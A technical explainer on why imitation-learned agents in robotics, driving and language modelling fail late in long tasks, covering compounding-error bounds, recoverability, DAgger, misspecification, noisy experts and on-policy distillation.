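# Detecting Long-Horizon Failures of Imitation-Learned Agents from Sampled Trajectories

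## Imitation-learned agents and failures that appear late

Imitation learning transfers a skill from an expert to a learning system through examples. Showing a robot how to load a dishwasher is often easier than writing down the right action for every situation, or writing a formula that scores behaviour and letting the robot search for a high score. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives this as the usual motive for imitation learning, and notes that the expert may be a human operator, an existing control program or a set of historical data. Agents that learn this way now drive cars, handle objects and write text. Such an agent can match its expert closely from one step to the next and still fail hundreds of steps into a task, after a short trial would have ended.

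### A task of 1,000 steps

A household robot might clear a table in 1,000 steps, carrying the dishes one at a time to a dishwasher, loading them and shutting the door. At each step the robot is in some *state*, which here means the positions of its arms, the dishes and the door. It takes an *action* from a fixed list of small movements, and the action and chance together determine the next state. The robot's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action, or a probability for each action, in a given state. A full sequence of states and actions is a *trajectory*, or run, and the number of steps in it is the *horizon*, H.

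Suppose a robot learns a job from recordings of a human operator steering it through that job many times. The operator's policy is called the *expert*. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) allows the expert to be any policy, optimal or not. If the operator always takes the long way round the table, a faithful copy will too.

Suppose that, in states the expert visits, the robot disagrees with the expert once in 10,000 steps. Its *per-step error* is then ε = 0.0001. To measure this error, an engineer sets aside some of the expert's recordings before training. After training, the engineer feeds the robot each recorded state and counts how often its action differs from the expert's. A hundred recordings hold 100,000 steps, so the engineer should find about ten mismatches. Counting works because the robot picks its actions from a list. With a continuous action, such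 as a steering angle, two policies almost never agree exactly, so the engineer has to measure the difference between the two actions.

Each step may earn a reward, and the sum over a run is the *total reward*. The reward range, R, is the largest total a run can earn when the smallest is set to zero. The robot might earn a single point if the table is clear and the door shut at the end (R = 1), or one point for every step on which the job is going properly (R = 1,000). The *imitation gap* is the expert's expected total reward minus the imitator's, each acting on its own. With the single-point reward, if the operator succeeds in 99 runs out of 100 and the robot in 90, the gap is 0.09. With the per-step reward, the gap also depends on when the robot fails, since a robot that jams permanently at step 300 loses 700 points and one that jams at step 950 loses 50. The learner's data contains only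 the recorded states and actions, not the rewards.

### Behaviour cloning and the log loss

The simplest and most widely used form of imitation learning is *behaviour cloning*. It treats the recordings as a supervised-learning problem, with the state as the input and the expert's action as the correct output. The policy, usually a neural network, assigns a probability to every available action. The *log loss* at each recorded step is the negative logarithm of the probability the policy assigned to the expert's action. The loss is about 0.01 for a probability of 0.99, 0.69 for 0.5, and 4.6 for 0.01, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Training adjusts the policy to reduce the sum of these losses over all steps of all recordings.

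Because a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, this procedure chooses the policy under which the complete recorded runs are most probable. This is maximum likelihood estimation, and Foster and colleagues base their analysis on it. For continuous actions, engineers often use the squared difference between the policy's action and the recorded one instead.

The imitation loss does not account for the consequences of an action. If the policy gives the expert's action the same probability in two states, the loss is the same for both, even if a mistake in one would drop a plate and a mistake in the other would set a cup down a centimetre too far to the left.

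### Training on the expert's states, acting on its own

The recordings, including those set aside for testing, contain only states that the operator reached. If the robot would have let go of a plate at step 400, the recording still shows the plate in the gripper at step 401. Such a test is *open-loop*, meaning that the robot's actions don't affect what it sees next. In deployment the robot runs *closed-loop*, so if it lets go of the plate at step 400, it sees a plate on the floor at step 401. Because the operator never dropped a plate, the robot has no example of what to do next, and the figure of one mismatch in 10,000 does not cover this state. This difference between the states in the recordings and the states the robot reaches on its own is called covariate shift.

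*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) reports failures of cloned agents in two video games. In a racing game with continuous steering and a track that floats in space, one lap gave about 1,000 data points, close to the table-clearing robot's horizon. The cloned driver kept falling off, and more laps from the human expert did not help, because the laps were nearly all alike and none contained a recovery. In Super Mario Bros., where the action is a choice of buttons, the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from well away. The clone often got stuck right against an obstacle, because no recording showed how to get out. In both games, the learners did much better once the expert also labelled states that the learners had reached.

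*Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak, 2025) describes the winning entry in the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest of 50 simulated household tasks. The policy learned continuous arm and base movements from 10,000 demonstrations. Whenever an operator failed at part of a task during data collection, the organisers rolled the simulation back to the start of that part, so the recordings contain hardly any errors. The trained robot would sometimes close its gripper on empty air. The data had almost no examples of a gripper reopening after such a grasp, and the robot got stuck. The team added a hand-written rule that opens the gripper if it is closed at a stage where it was never closed in the demonstrations. This roughly doubled the success rate on selected tasks where failed grasps were common. The mechanism is clear, but the factor of two is approximate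 because the team says it put winning ahead of controlled comparisons.

*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison for driving. The researchers trained one driving network in several ways and scored it in a simulator built from real scenes. It scored 18.6 after cloning, and 30.1 after training in which it drove by itself while a teacher policy supplied the right path from each position it reached. When they placed a car driven by the cloned network near the edge of the road, it steered too little and left the road, although a slow, careful turn would have saved it.

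### Four ways a failure can be late

A *late failure* is one that becomes visible only after many steps, so it does not appear in runs that are cut short. Late failures can have quite different causes.

Small deviations can add up to a failure that appears late. According to *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), a car that learns only from recordings of human driving "will slowly drift off the road", so NVIDIA's engineers added images of the car displaced from the lane centre or turned away from the road's direction. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) describes a small wheeled robot, a Husky, that still drifted off a path after following it for a few tens of metres. The team suspected that the network had learned to correct a sideways shift but not a heading at an angle to the path. Such drift can happen without any single steering command being far wrong, and a trial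 over only the first few metres would have missed it.

A rare mistake can also appear late because more steps give it more chances to occur. Suppose each step of the table-clearing job carries the same 1-in-10,000 chance of a mismatch, whatever went before. A trial of 100 steps then contains a mismatch about 1% of the time, and a full run about 9.5% of the time. (The chance of failure at a given step, called the *hazard*, may not be constant in practice.) *WatchAct* (2026), a benchmark for robots that act on what they have watched a person do, reports that long tasks are difficult because the robot has to succeed at every step. In one trial, the robot picked up the cola but failed to pour it. The contest winners' results show a similar pattern. On held-out trials, their robot met 26% of the goal conditions on average but finished only about 12% of the runs. Larchenko and colleagues attribute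 the difficulty of completing longer tasks to the greater number of steps.

Some early mistakes cause visible failures only much later, so looking for the fault where the run visibly broke will miss it. At step 150 the robot sets a pan at the back of the dishwasher with its handle sticking out. For the next 800 steps it works just as the operator would, and at step 980 the door will not shut. In the household contest, a failed grasp sometimes left the robot unable to reach what it needed, so it could no longer finish the task. Language models can fail in a similar way. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) studies models that answer questions in several languages from documents in English. When a model slips into the wrong language or uses the evidence poorly, the mistake becomes part of the text it continues from and leads to further errors.

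Some situations arise only late in a task. In one of the contest's tasks, the robot has to turn on a radio, and the camera image of it lifting the radio at the start is nearly identical to the image of it putting the radio back at the end. A policy that acts on the current image alone cannot distinguish the two. The team had the network estimate which stage of the task it had reached and took a vote over its last three estimates. Trials that stop before the robot puts the radio back give no information about how it handles that step, however many are run.

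The average error rate can hide this last case completely. The table-clearing robot shuts the dishwasher door once per run. If it gets that step wrong in one run out of ten and matches the operator on the other 999 steps, its average per-step error is 0.1 divided by 1,000, or 0.0001. The average would be the same if its mistakes were spread evenly over the run.

Failures in practice have a mix of causes. Larchenko and colleagues labelled the causes of failure in 15 of their 50 tasks. Clumsy grasping and releasing accounted for about a third, followed by steps done in the wrong order, and then by odd behaviour that they attributed to unfamiliar states. These are one team's judgements about one robot, but they are some evidence against attributing every long-run failure to accumulated drift.

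### Robots, cars and language models

Behavior cloning is common where demonstrations are easier to get than a good reward function. Rowe and colleagues call it the dominant way to train driving models that plan a path directly from camera images. *Pixel* (2026), which describes a mobile robot with arms, calls it widely used throughout robot learning.

Language models are also first trained by behaviour cloning. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and a run is a complete text. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) points out that pretraining on a large body of text and supervised fine-tuning on chosen examples are both next-token prediction, and so both are behaviour cloning. The expert is whoever wrote the text. The mismatch between training and use also occurs in language models, where it is called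 *exposure bias*. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) explains that during training the model always continues from the true text, however wrong its last prediction was, whereas in use it continues from its own output.

Reinforcement learning usually follows imitation learning and has a different objective. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) compares the two: fine-tuning lowers the log loss on recorded demonstrations, while reinforcement learning raises the expected reward of responses that the model generates. During reinforcement learning, the model therefore trains on its own behaviour, including its mistakes, and receives a score for the result instead of an action to copy. *What Broke & Why* (2026) argues that imitation can teach any behaviour that people can demonstrate, but not behaviour that they can only judge. Its search agent needed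 fine-tuning as well as reinforcement learning, because it produced no well-formed output to grade until it had learned the task format.

On-policy distillation lies between the two, and *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (2026) classifies it as online imitation. The model generates its own text and learns to match a stronger model's token probabilities on that text, so it still imitates an expert, but in states it reached itself.

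The theory of imitation therefore applies to robot and driving policies trained only by cloning, and to language models trained only by pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. After reinforcement learning, a language model may still fail late in any of the four ways, but theorems about cloning no longer bound how badly it fails.

For the table-clearing robot, one mismatch in 10,000 steps can lead to very different outcomes. The robot may correct each slip within a few steps and lose almost nothing, or each slip may ruin the rest of the run. In the worst case, the bound that Ross and colleagues restate grows with the square of the horizon. How large can the imitation gap become for a given per-step error and horizon? And how could someone detect it from a limited number of recorded runs?

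## Compounding error and the ability to recover

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) proves a bound for an agent that chooses from a finite list of actions and learns by imitation alone. If each step costs between 0 and 1 and the imitator's per-step error on the expert's states is ε, its expected total cost over H steps exceeds the expert's by at most H²ε. This extra cost is the imitation gap if each point of reward counts as a cost avoided. For the table-clearing robot, with H = 1,000 and ε = 0.0001, the bound is 100 points out of 1,000.

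### Where the square comes from

Suppose the operator and the robot do the same job with the same luck, so that if both take the same action in the same state, the same thing happens to both. They then stay in identical states until they first choose different actions.

Let ε(t) be the probability that the robot would act differently in the state the operator reaches at step t. The average of these probabilities is ε, so they add up to Hε. A first disagreement at step t has to happen in a state that the operator reached, so its probability is at most ε(t). Counting step t itself, H − t + 1 steps remain, and each can cost at most 1 more than it would have cost the operator. The expected extra cost is therefore at most

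H·ε(1) + (H − 1)·ε(2) + … + 1·ε(H).

No multiplier in this sum exceeds H, so the whole sum is at most H × Hε, or H²ε.

One factor of H counts the chances to go wrong, and the other is the reward at stake. With a general reward range R, the same argument gives R × Hε. A robot that earns a single point for a finished job can lose at most 0.1 of that point.

A small decision problem, which *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) calls CLIFF, shows the quadratic growth. A walker follows a cliff edge and earns a point for each step on the path. One wrong step takes it over the edge, and it earns nothing from then on. If a clone has a 1-in-10,000 chance of stepping off at every step, the probability that it has fallen by step t is 1 − 0.9999^t. Summing this over 1,000 steps gives an expected loss of about 48 points. This is roughly half the H²ε bound, because a fall comes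 halfway through the run on average. It is slightly less than half because a walker can fall only once.

The expected loss depends heavily on when the error occurs. Suppose the clone steps off with probability 0.1 at the first step and never errs again. Its average per-step error is still 0.0001, but its expected loss is now 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 points, exactly the bound. If it instead has that 0.1 probability of stepping off only at the last step, the expected loss is 0.1 points.

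Ross and colleagues also cite a 2006 example by Kääriäinen, in which a program predicts a sequence, using its previous output as input. The formula for the expected number of mistakes applies when each output has two possible values and one slip makes every later output wrong until a second slip corrects the error. For the robot's error rate and horizon, the formula gives about 47 mistakes.

This kind of loss can occur even if the clone never meets an unfamiliar state. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2020) studies cloning with finitely many states and actions, in tasks with no fixed end where later rewards count for less. In its example, the first action leads permanently either to a state with a reward of 1 per step or to one with a reward of −1. The expert picks the good state 90% of the time and the clone 85% of the time. If the discounting makes the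 task effectively 1,000 steps long, the clone's total reward is on average about 100 points lower than the expert's. The expert's recordings include both the good state and the bad one.

### What the bound does not predict

The theorem turns a given error rate into a worst-case gap, but it does not predict the error rate a learner will reach with a given amount of data. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) points out that a learner needs only one recorded run to match the expert perfectly on Ross and Bagnell's own hard example.

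Cloning also does well on several standard tests. In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) trained clones on 25 expert runs for each of several simulated control tasks. On CartPole, a pole-balancing task with discrete actions, the clone matched the expert's score of 500. On Walker2d, a walking task with continuous actions, it averaged 5,349 against the expert's 5,496. On Ant it did worse, at 3,353 against 4,186, though with a very wide spread. They attribute the results to the clones' networks being able to represent the expert's policy, so that training could bring the error close to zero. They conclude that these tests are too easy to show the compounding that engineers meet in real driving and robotics. I would not read the scores as evidence against the quadratic bound, since the bound is also small when ε is near zero.

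### A slip that the expert could repair

In a variant of a problem that Swamy and colleagues call LOOP, the robot can recover from a mistake. It is always either on track or off track. The right action is *continue* when it is on track and *return* when it is off track. A right action earns a point and leaves the robot on track, while a wrong one earns nothing and leaves it off track. The operator never makes a mistake, so the recordings contain no example of *return*.

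Suppose the clone slips with probability 0.0001 on track and always chooses *continue* off track. It loses about 48 points, just as on the cliff, although the operator could have repaired the slip in one step. Its error is 0.0001 on the operator's states but about 0.048 on its own, about 480 times higher, because it disagrees with the operator at every step it spends off track.

Spencer and colleagues describe the same pattern in driving. A driver who is braking now was usually braking a moment ago, so a network that receives its previous action as an input can predict the recorded actions well by repeating that action. If the network brakes by mistake, it keeps braking, even though releasing the brake would be enough to recover.

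### The recoverability bound

*Recoverability*, μ, is the largest drop in expected reward that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. For any state the imitator can reach and any action available there, the drop is the expected remaining reward when the expert acts from that state onward, minus the expected remaining reward when the agent takes that action and the expert does the rest. μ is 1 in the LOOP variant and 1,000 on the cliff, where a wrong action at the first step loses all the reward.

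Ross and colleagues proved that the imitation gap is at most μHε, where ε is now the error on the imitator's own states. The proof switches from expert to imitator one step at a time. Let G(t) be the expected total reward when the imitator acts for the first t steps and the expert finishes the run. G(0) is then the expert's reward and G(H) the imitator's, and the gap splits into H pieces:

G(0) − G(H) = [G(0) − G(1)] + [G(1) − G(2)] + … + [G(H − 1) − G(H)].

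In the piece for step t, the imitator acts in both runs through step t − 1, so they reach step t with the same distribution of states. They differ only in who acts at step t, and the expert finishes both. The loss is zero if the imitator and the expert choose the same action at step t, and at most μ if they don't. Each piece is therefore at most μ times the probability that they disagree at step t on the imitator's states. These probabilities add up to Hε, so the gap is at most μHε.

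With μ = 1 and an own-state error of 1 in 10,000, the bound is 0.1 points out of 1,000. The clone in the LOOP variant has an own-state error of 0.048, so its bound is 48 points, which is what it actually loses. A low own-state error gives much less protection on the cliff, where μ is 1,000. Every action is equally useless after a fall, so no further disagreement need occur and the own-state error can be as low as 0.000095, but the bound is still 95 points.

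How much a given μ matters also depends on the reward range. When μ = 1, a slip loses a thousandth of the total reward if the robot earns one point for each good step of a 1,000-step task, but it can lose everything if the robot earns a single point for finishing the task.

An engineer with only the operator's recordings cannot measure the own-state error directly, but can sometimes put an upper bound on it. Suppose that, at every step, the robot is at most C times as likely as the operator to be in any state. Its own-state error is then at most C times the error on the recordings, and Spencer and colleagues obtain a bound of CμHε for cloning, where ε is again measured on the expert's states. With C = 10 and μ = 1, the robot loses at most 1 point. If the robot reaches a state that the operator never visits, no finite C exists, and only the quadratic bound applies.

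These proofs count disagreements, which suits discrete actions. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that in some control problems with continuous actions, the gap can grow exponentially with the horizon.

### DAgger

Ross and colleagues designed an algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), to lower the error on the learner's own states. It needs an expert who can answer questions during training:

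1. Start with an empty dataset and any policy.
2. Run the task. At each step, let the expert act with probability β and the current learner otherwise. Usually β = 1 in the first round, which then collects ordinary demonstrations. In the simplest version β = 0 in every later round.
3. Ask the expert which action it would take in each state that these runs reached, whoever was acting at the time.
4. Add these states and answers to the dataset, keeping everything from earlier rounds.
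5. Retrain the policy on the whole dataset.
6. Return to line 2. After the last round, keep the policy that does best in validation.

In the LOOP variant, the first learner to go off track produces a series of states that the operator labels *return*. The next round of training includes these states.

The guarantee compares the learners with the single policy that has the lowest error, ε*, on the states from all rounds. Under the theorem's assumptions, the learners' average error on their own states approaches ε* as the number of rounds grows. At least one learner does no worse than this average, so the recoverability bound limits its gap to at most μHε* plus a constant.

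The theorem requires a strongly convex loss (shaped like a bowl, with one lowest point), which the loss of a deep network is not. The required number of rounds grows roughly as μH if each round has unlimited runs, and the stated requirement grows as μ²H² if the number of runs per round is fixed. For the robot with μ = 1, these are on the order of a thousand and a million rounds, whereas the experiments used 20. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that ε* is small. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) points out that if no policy the learner can represent matches the expert, some error remains regardless of the algorithm or computing power.

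In the racing game, where extra expert laps had not helped the clone, DAgger trained a simple linear controller that set the steering five times a second from a shrunken image of the track. Each of 20 rounds added one lap of training data. An earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, which mixes policies from successive rounds, produced a controller that still fell off the track about twice a lap after 20 rounds. The controller trained with DAgger almost never fell off after 5 rounds and never did after 15. Because the steering was continuous, the bound for discrete actions does not directly explain this result.

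In Super Mario Bros., where the actions are discrete button presses, the score was the average distance Mario covered on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. Each round of training added 5,000 labelled states. After 20 rounds, the simplest version of DAgger reached 2,980. A version that halved β each round reached 3,030, perhaps because the expert's occasional moves freed Mario from obstacles and produced more varied data. Learning was much slower when β shrank by only a tenth per round. The best version covered only about 70% of an average stage.

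The same team also tested DAgger on handwriting recognition, where the program identifies a word one letter at a time and uses its previous prediction to help predict the next letter. DAgger raised accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5%. There was less compounding error to remove because the words average about eight letters and an earlier prediction affects only a small part of the input.

### Mistakes that are hard to undo

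When the table-clearing robot closes its gripper on empty air, the operator would open it and try again. If that takes 15 steps, the slip lowers the score by about 15 points. With μ = 15 and an error rate of 1 in 10,000 in the states the robot itself reaches, the gap is at most 1.5 points. Spencer and colleagues analyse a similar problem where recovery takes k steps. In that problem, DAgger's gap grows as kHε, while cloning can still lose on the order of H²ε.

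Some errors, such as breaking a plate, can't be undone by any later action. Swamy and colleagues prove that in some unrecoverable tasks, an error of κ in a single state can lead to a total loss on the order of κH², even if an expert can label every state. To keep the loss per step from growing, the learner would have to halve its error each time the task doubled in length. *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) likewise notes that when μ is large enough, DAgger's guarantee is no better than the cloning bound.

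The same limit appears when we count recorded runs instead of assuming an error rate. For a task with S states, N recorded runs and an expert that always acts the same way in a given state, *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) shows that cloning can achieve a gap of order SH²/N, and that querying the expert cannot improve on cloning in the worst case. This is compatible with DAgger's better guarantee because that guarantee depends on μ being small.

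The expert may also fail to recover from a mistake that somebody else could repair. For example, the pan handle left sticking out at step 150 jams the dishwasher door at step 980. An operator who notices the handle at once turns the pan and loses only a few steps. The mistake then has a small μ, however much damage it does if left alone, and every later step at which the robot ignores the pan counts as another disagreement. An operator who does not notice the handle keeps loading until the door jams, and loses about 20 points under the per-step reward, or the entire point if only a finished job counts. With this operator as the expert, DAgger would record "carry on" as the right answer for 800 steps. It could still teach the robot to place the pan properly initially, but not to make a repair that the operator does not know.

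A learner that averages an expert's corrections can fail even when the expert is competent. Swamy and colleagues simulated a drone flying through a forest, where the expert avoided trees by passing on either side. A learner trained to match the average steering command flew straight into a tree. DAgger did not help, because it averaged the new labels in the same way. A learner scored instead on swerving clear in either direction got through the forest. This was a toy problem with continuous steering, and a policy that gives separate probabilities to left and right could in principle keep both options.

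### Expert time and risk

DAgger requires an expert label for every state its runs reach. At five labels a second, a 1,000-label lap of the racing game takes about 200 seconds, so the 15 rounds before the kart stopped falling off the track took about 50 minutes of expert steering. The 20 rounds in Super Mario Bros. required 100,000 labels, but a program supplied them. On-policy distillation also avoids needing a person at every step, because a stronger language model provides the labels.

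Human labelling is harder than ordinary driving because the person must give the right steering command at each moment while the learner controls the car, so their corrections have no visible effect. Spencer and colleagues consider this impractical in many settings and propose using a simulator and the existing recordings instead. However, their guarantees that rely on reweighting the recordings hold only if the expert has visited every state the learner reaches.

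The learner also has to act before it is competent. In the racing game a fall did little harm, because the program put the kart back in the middle of the track, but a household robot may break the plate it is learning to hold. Letting the expert act more often in early rounds reduces this risk, but the guarantee requires the expert's share of the actions to shrink towards zero.

The labels are even less useful when mistakes are rare. If the table-clearing robot slips once in 10,000 steps, labeling 20 full runs produces 20,000 labels, but only about two of those runs include a slip. The expert spends nearly all the time labeling states that the original recordings already covered.

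## Limited models, noisy experts and missing information

In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster and colleagues prove that cloning with the log loss can match an expert over whole runs without needing more recordings as the horizon grows. The proof requires that the learner can represent the expert's policy, but a small language model cannot reproduce everything that people write. It also treats the recorded actions as the behaviour worth copying, although an operator's hand sometimes slips. Finally, it assumes that the robot acts on the same state as the operator, but a robot's camera may not see behind a stack of bowls.

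The theorem measures how close the imitator is to the expert by the squared Hellinger distance between the distributions of their complete runs. To calculate it, take the square roots of the probabilities that the two policies give to a run, square the difference between the roots, and add up the results over all possible runs. (With continuous actions, the sum becomes an integral.) The total is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 2 if they have no run in common, and a small value guarantees a small imitation gap.

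### When no available policy equals the expert

Under *misspecification*, no policy the learner can represent equals the expert. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, ask how much worse than the best available policy the learner's choice can then be. They look for guarantees of the form

D²(learned policy) ≤ C × D²(best available policy) + statistical error,

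where D² is the squared Hellinger distance from the expert's runs. The statistical error shrinks to zero as recordings accumulate. The multiplier C, which is at least 1, is the *approximation factor*, and it limits the error that remains with unlimited data.

With the log loss, C can grow in proportion to the horizon H. In some tasks, the best available policy has a squared distance of at most ε², but cloning selects one with a squared distance on the order of Hε². (Here ε is a distance, not the per-step error.) If ε² is 0.0001 and H is 1,000, the best policy's squared distance is at most 0.0001, while the cloned policy's is roughly 0.1.

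This happens because a single run can add at most a fixed amount to the distance but can add to the log loss at every step. Suppose one kitchen in 1,000 is a mirror image of the rest, and the learner has to choose between two policies. Policy A copies the operator perfectly in ordinary kitchens, but in a mirrored one it gives the operator's action a probability of only 0.5 at each of 1,000 steps. Policy B copies the operator perfectly except at one of the 1,000 steps in an ordinary kitchen, where it gives the operator's action a probability of 0.6.

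Policy A has a log loss of 693 in a mirrored kitchen and zero elsewhere, which averages 0.69 per run. Policy B averages 0.51. Given enough recordings, training therefore selects B, even though B departs from the operator in 40% of runs and A does so in one run in 1,000. If the job took only 100 steps, A's average loss would be 0.07 and training would select A.

In recorded runs, B's mistakes all occur at the same step. Its average per-step error is only 0.0004, so its overall score on held-out recordings looks good. The fault is obvious when the error is broken down by step. More recordings would not help, because they would only make B more certain to be selected. A larger network that could copy the operator in both kinds of kitchen would remove the error.

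Rohatgi and colleagues show that C is roughly H log W for the log loss, where W is the largest factor by which the expert's probability for an action can exceed a candidate's. If a candidate gives zero probability to an action that the expert takes even once in the recordings, its loss is infinite and training rejects it, however good it is otherwise. The log loss avoids the factor of H if some candidate is close to the expert in χ²-divergence, a stricter measure that becomes large when a candidate gives far too little probability to a run that the expert produces, but Policy A is very far from the expert by this measure.

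### Why efficient training keeps the factor of H

The recordings contain enough information to do better, because an existing statistical method, the ρ-estimator, achieves a constant C that does not depend on the horizon. For each complete run, it takes the ratio of the probabilities that two candidates give to the expert's actions and converts it into a score between −1 and 1. It then selects the candidate that loses by the least to its strongest rival. In the kitchen example, A loses at most one point on a mirrored run, while B loses about 0.13 points on every ordinary run, so the method selects A.

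The ρ-estimator makes it easy to compare two candidate policies, but training a neural network with it is much harder. The search has to compare every policy with its strongest competitor, and each score depends on a product of H probabilities that can't be separated into per-step terms. Rohatgi and colleagues consider the method impractical for large sets of policies. They suggest training several policies with the log loss on separate portions of the data, then using the ρ-estimator to choose among them. This makes a good result more dependable, but C still grows with H.

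They also prove that, in the worst case, C is at least proportional to H for any learner that settles its rule for each step in turn, using only the expert's behaviour up to that step. This holds even if the learner knows the expert's policy exactly. However, in the task used for the proof, the best available policy has a squared distance of 2^−H. When H = 1,000, multiplying that by 1,000 still leaves a negligible error, so the theorem doesn't show that such a learner must perform badly.

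A further theorem covers algorithms of any design, for simple language models with two possible tokens. It uses the standard cryptographic assumption that no fast algorithm can recover a certain kind of hidden rule from noisy examples. Under this assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can reduce C to a constant, or even to a power of log H. The theorem does not rule out reducing C to a factor such as √H. One of the paper's algorithms learns blocks of K tokens together and lowers C to about H/K, but the computation it needs rises steeply with K.

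All of these results concern imitation alone. The general bounds apply to discrete or continuous actions, and the cryptographic result is for discrete ones. The paper reports no experiments, so the size of C for a real robot or language model remains unknown.

### Recordings of an expert who slips

Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, study an expert whose recorded actions are sometimes wrong. At each step, the expert follows a clean policy with probability 1 − η and otherwise draws an action from a noise distribution:

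recorded policy = (1 − η) × clean policy + η × noise.

The run then continues from whichever action the expert took. The learner trains by imitation alone, with discrete actions, to match the clean policy. In the simplest version, the learner is given η and the noise distribution, so it can search for the clean policy whose noisy version makes the recordings most probable.

Noise makes different policies look more alike. To see by how much, compare the expert with a candidate. Noise multiplies the difference between their probabilities for any action by 1 − η. The squared distance depends on the square of that difference, so a disagreement at the current step keeps a share on the order of (1 − η)². (This requires that the noise does not strongly favour actions that the two policies take only rarely. Policies that always take the same action in a given state meet the condition automatically.)

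A disagreement at a later step is visible only if both policies can take the same actions up to that point. Noise can shrink this overlap by a factor of 1 − η at every intervening step. Between the first step and the last there are H − 1 such factors, which makes H + 1 with the two from the disagreement itself. The published theorem allows one more:

D²(clean policies) ≤ constant × (1 − η)^−(H+2) × D²(noisy policies).

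With n recordings, the learner can reduce the distance between the noisy policies in proportion to 1/n. To guarantee the same accuracy for the clean policies, it needs (1 − η)^−(H+2) times as many recordings. If the operator slips at 1% of steps, this factor is about 2.8 for a 100-step task and about 24,000 for a 1,000-step task, so a 1,000-step task that needed 100 clean recordings could need 2.4 million noisy ones. If the operator slips at 0.1% of steps, the factor for 1,000 steps is only 2.7. The number of extra recordings therefore becomes a serious problem when the operator slips several times per run.

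Sriraman and colleagues construct tasks in which no algorithm that learns only from recordings can avoid exponential growth, even if the learner knows the noise and the noise-free expert always acts the same way in a given state. In these tasks, a wrong action leads to a dead end, and the rest of the recording is useless. If the expert slips on 1% of steps, 37% of recordings reach step 100 without a slip, but only about 4 in 100,000 reach step 1,000. Mistakes in kitchens are usually easier to recover from. An operator who fumbles a cup normally picks it up and carries on, so the later part of the recording is still useful, and the factor of 24,000 is probably far too pessimistic.

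A clone trained without correcting for noise will copy the expert's slips. It makes about ten per 1,000-step run, as often at the start as at the end, so 63% of 100-step trials contain at least one. Testing on held-out recordings doesn't reveal the problem, because they contain the same kind of slips and the clone can reach the lowest possible log loss by reproducing them. Training on more recordings only brings the clone's slip rate closer to the expert's.

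Correcting for the noise can remove these scattered errors. If dead ends are common, the remaining errors should occur mostly late in the run, which few clean recordings reach. More recordings would eventually remove those errors too, but it may be impossible to collect enough.

### On-policy distillation

Because the student acts during on-policy distillation and the expert only labels, an expert's slip produces one wrong label and leaves the rest of the run untouched. Sriraman and colleagues prove that, under the same condition on the noise, the squared distance between the student's runs and the clean expert's is at most a constant times

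1/(1 − η)² × the squared distance between the student's and the expert's noisy labels on the student's own runs.

For η = 0.01 this multiplier is 1.02 at any horizon. The student still needs enough runs to learn the labels. With the paper's general algorithm, NAIL (Noise-robust Aggregation for Imitation Learning), that number grows as H², and in the worst case it grows at least in proportion to H for any algorithm. If the clean expert always takes the same action in a given state, a second algorithm needs no more runs for a longer task. It doesn't require the noise to be specified in advance, provided that slips are not too frequent or too concentrated on one action.

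Unlike DAgger's guarantee, this advantage does not depend on recoverability. With a clean expert, Foster and colleagues found no such worst-case benefit from asking the expert for labels during training.

The first experiment used a small language model that added 31 numbers modulo 7 and wrote down the running total after each one. At each step, the noisy teacher replaced the total with a random number from 0 to 6 with probability 0.2. After its first wrong total, everything it wrote was random. Only about 0.3% of its runs were correct throughout, and a clone trained on 3 million of them never learned the task. Two versions of NAIL reached perfect accuracy, but cloning learned fastest when the teacher was clean.

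Standard on-policy distillation also failed with the noisy teacher, even though it labels the student's own states. It samples the student's tokens at random, whereas the NAIL versions always continue with the student's most probable token. The teacher's labels became random after a student's mistake too, so one unlucky sample spoiled the rest of the run. The team deliberately chose a harsh form of noise, and the clone trained on the noisy tokens without the correction that the theorem assumes, so the comparison probably overstates the online methods' advantage.

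The second experiment used GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The teacher had a billion parameters and the student 270 million. The student, already trained to follow instructions, initially solved 9% of the problems. With ordinary sampling, the teacher solved 60%, and the best online methods brought the student to roughly 40%, well ahead of cloning. The team then raised the teacher's sampling temperature to 4, which made its choices so random that its answers often turned into strings of meaningless characters. After this change, neither the teacher nor students trained by cloning or standard on-policy distillation solved any problems.

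The paper's main text reports that only one of the two versions of NAIL had any success under this noise, but an appendix reports that both passed the student's original 9%. A teacher that solves nothing can still teach because a higher temperature flattens a model's probabilities without changing their order. Given a sensible beginning written by the student, the teacher still ranks the same next token first as it would without the noise.

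### An expert who sees more

An operator may know that a bowl behind the stack is cracked even though the crack is not visible in the robot's camera image. If the operator acts differently in two situations that produce identical images, no policy based only on the image can match the operator in both. This is a form of misspecification that a larger network cannot fix.

*To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi et al., 2025) analyses tasks with discrete states and actions in which each observation may be misleading with a small probability δ. If the hidden state changes at random at every step and the expert's action depends on that state, earlier observations don't help, and the imitator errs at a rate of about δ per step however much it remembers. The chance that it departs from the expert at least once in a run of H steps grows in proportion to δH, up to a limit. For δ = 0.0001 and H = 1,000,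 this chance is about 10%.

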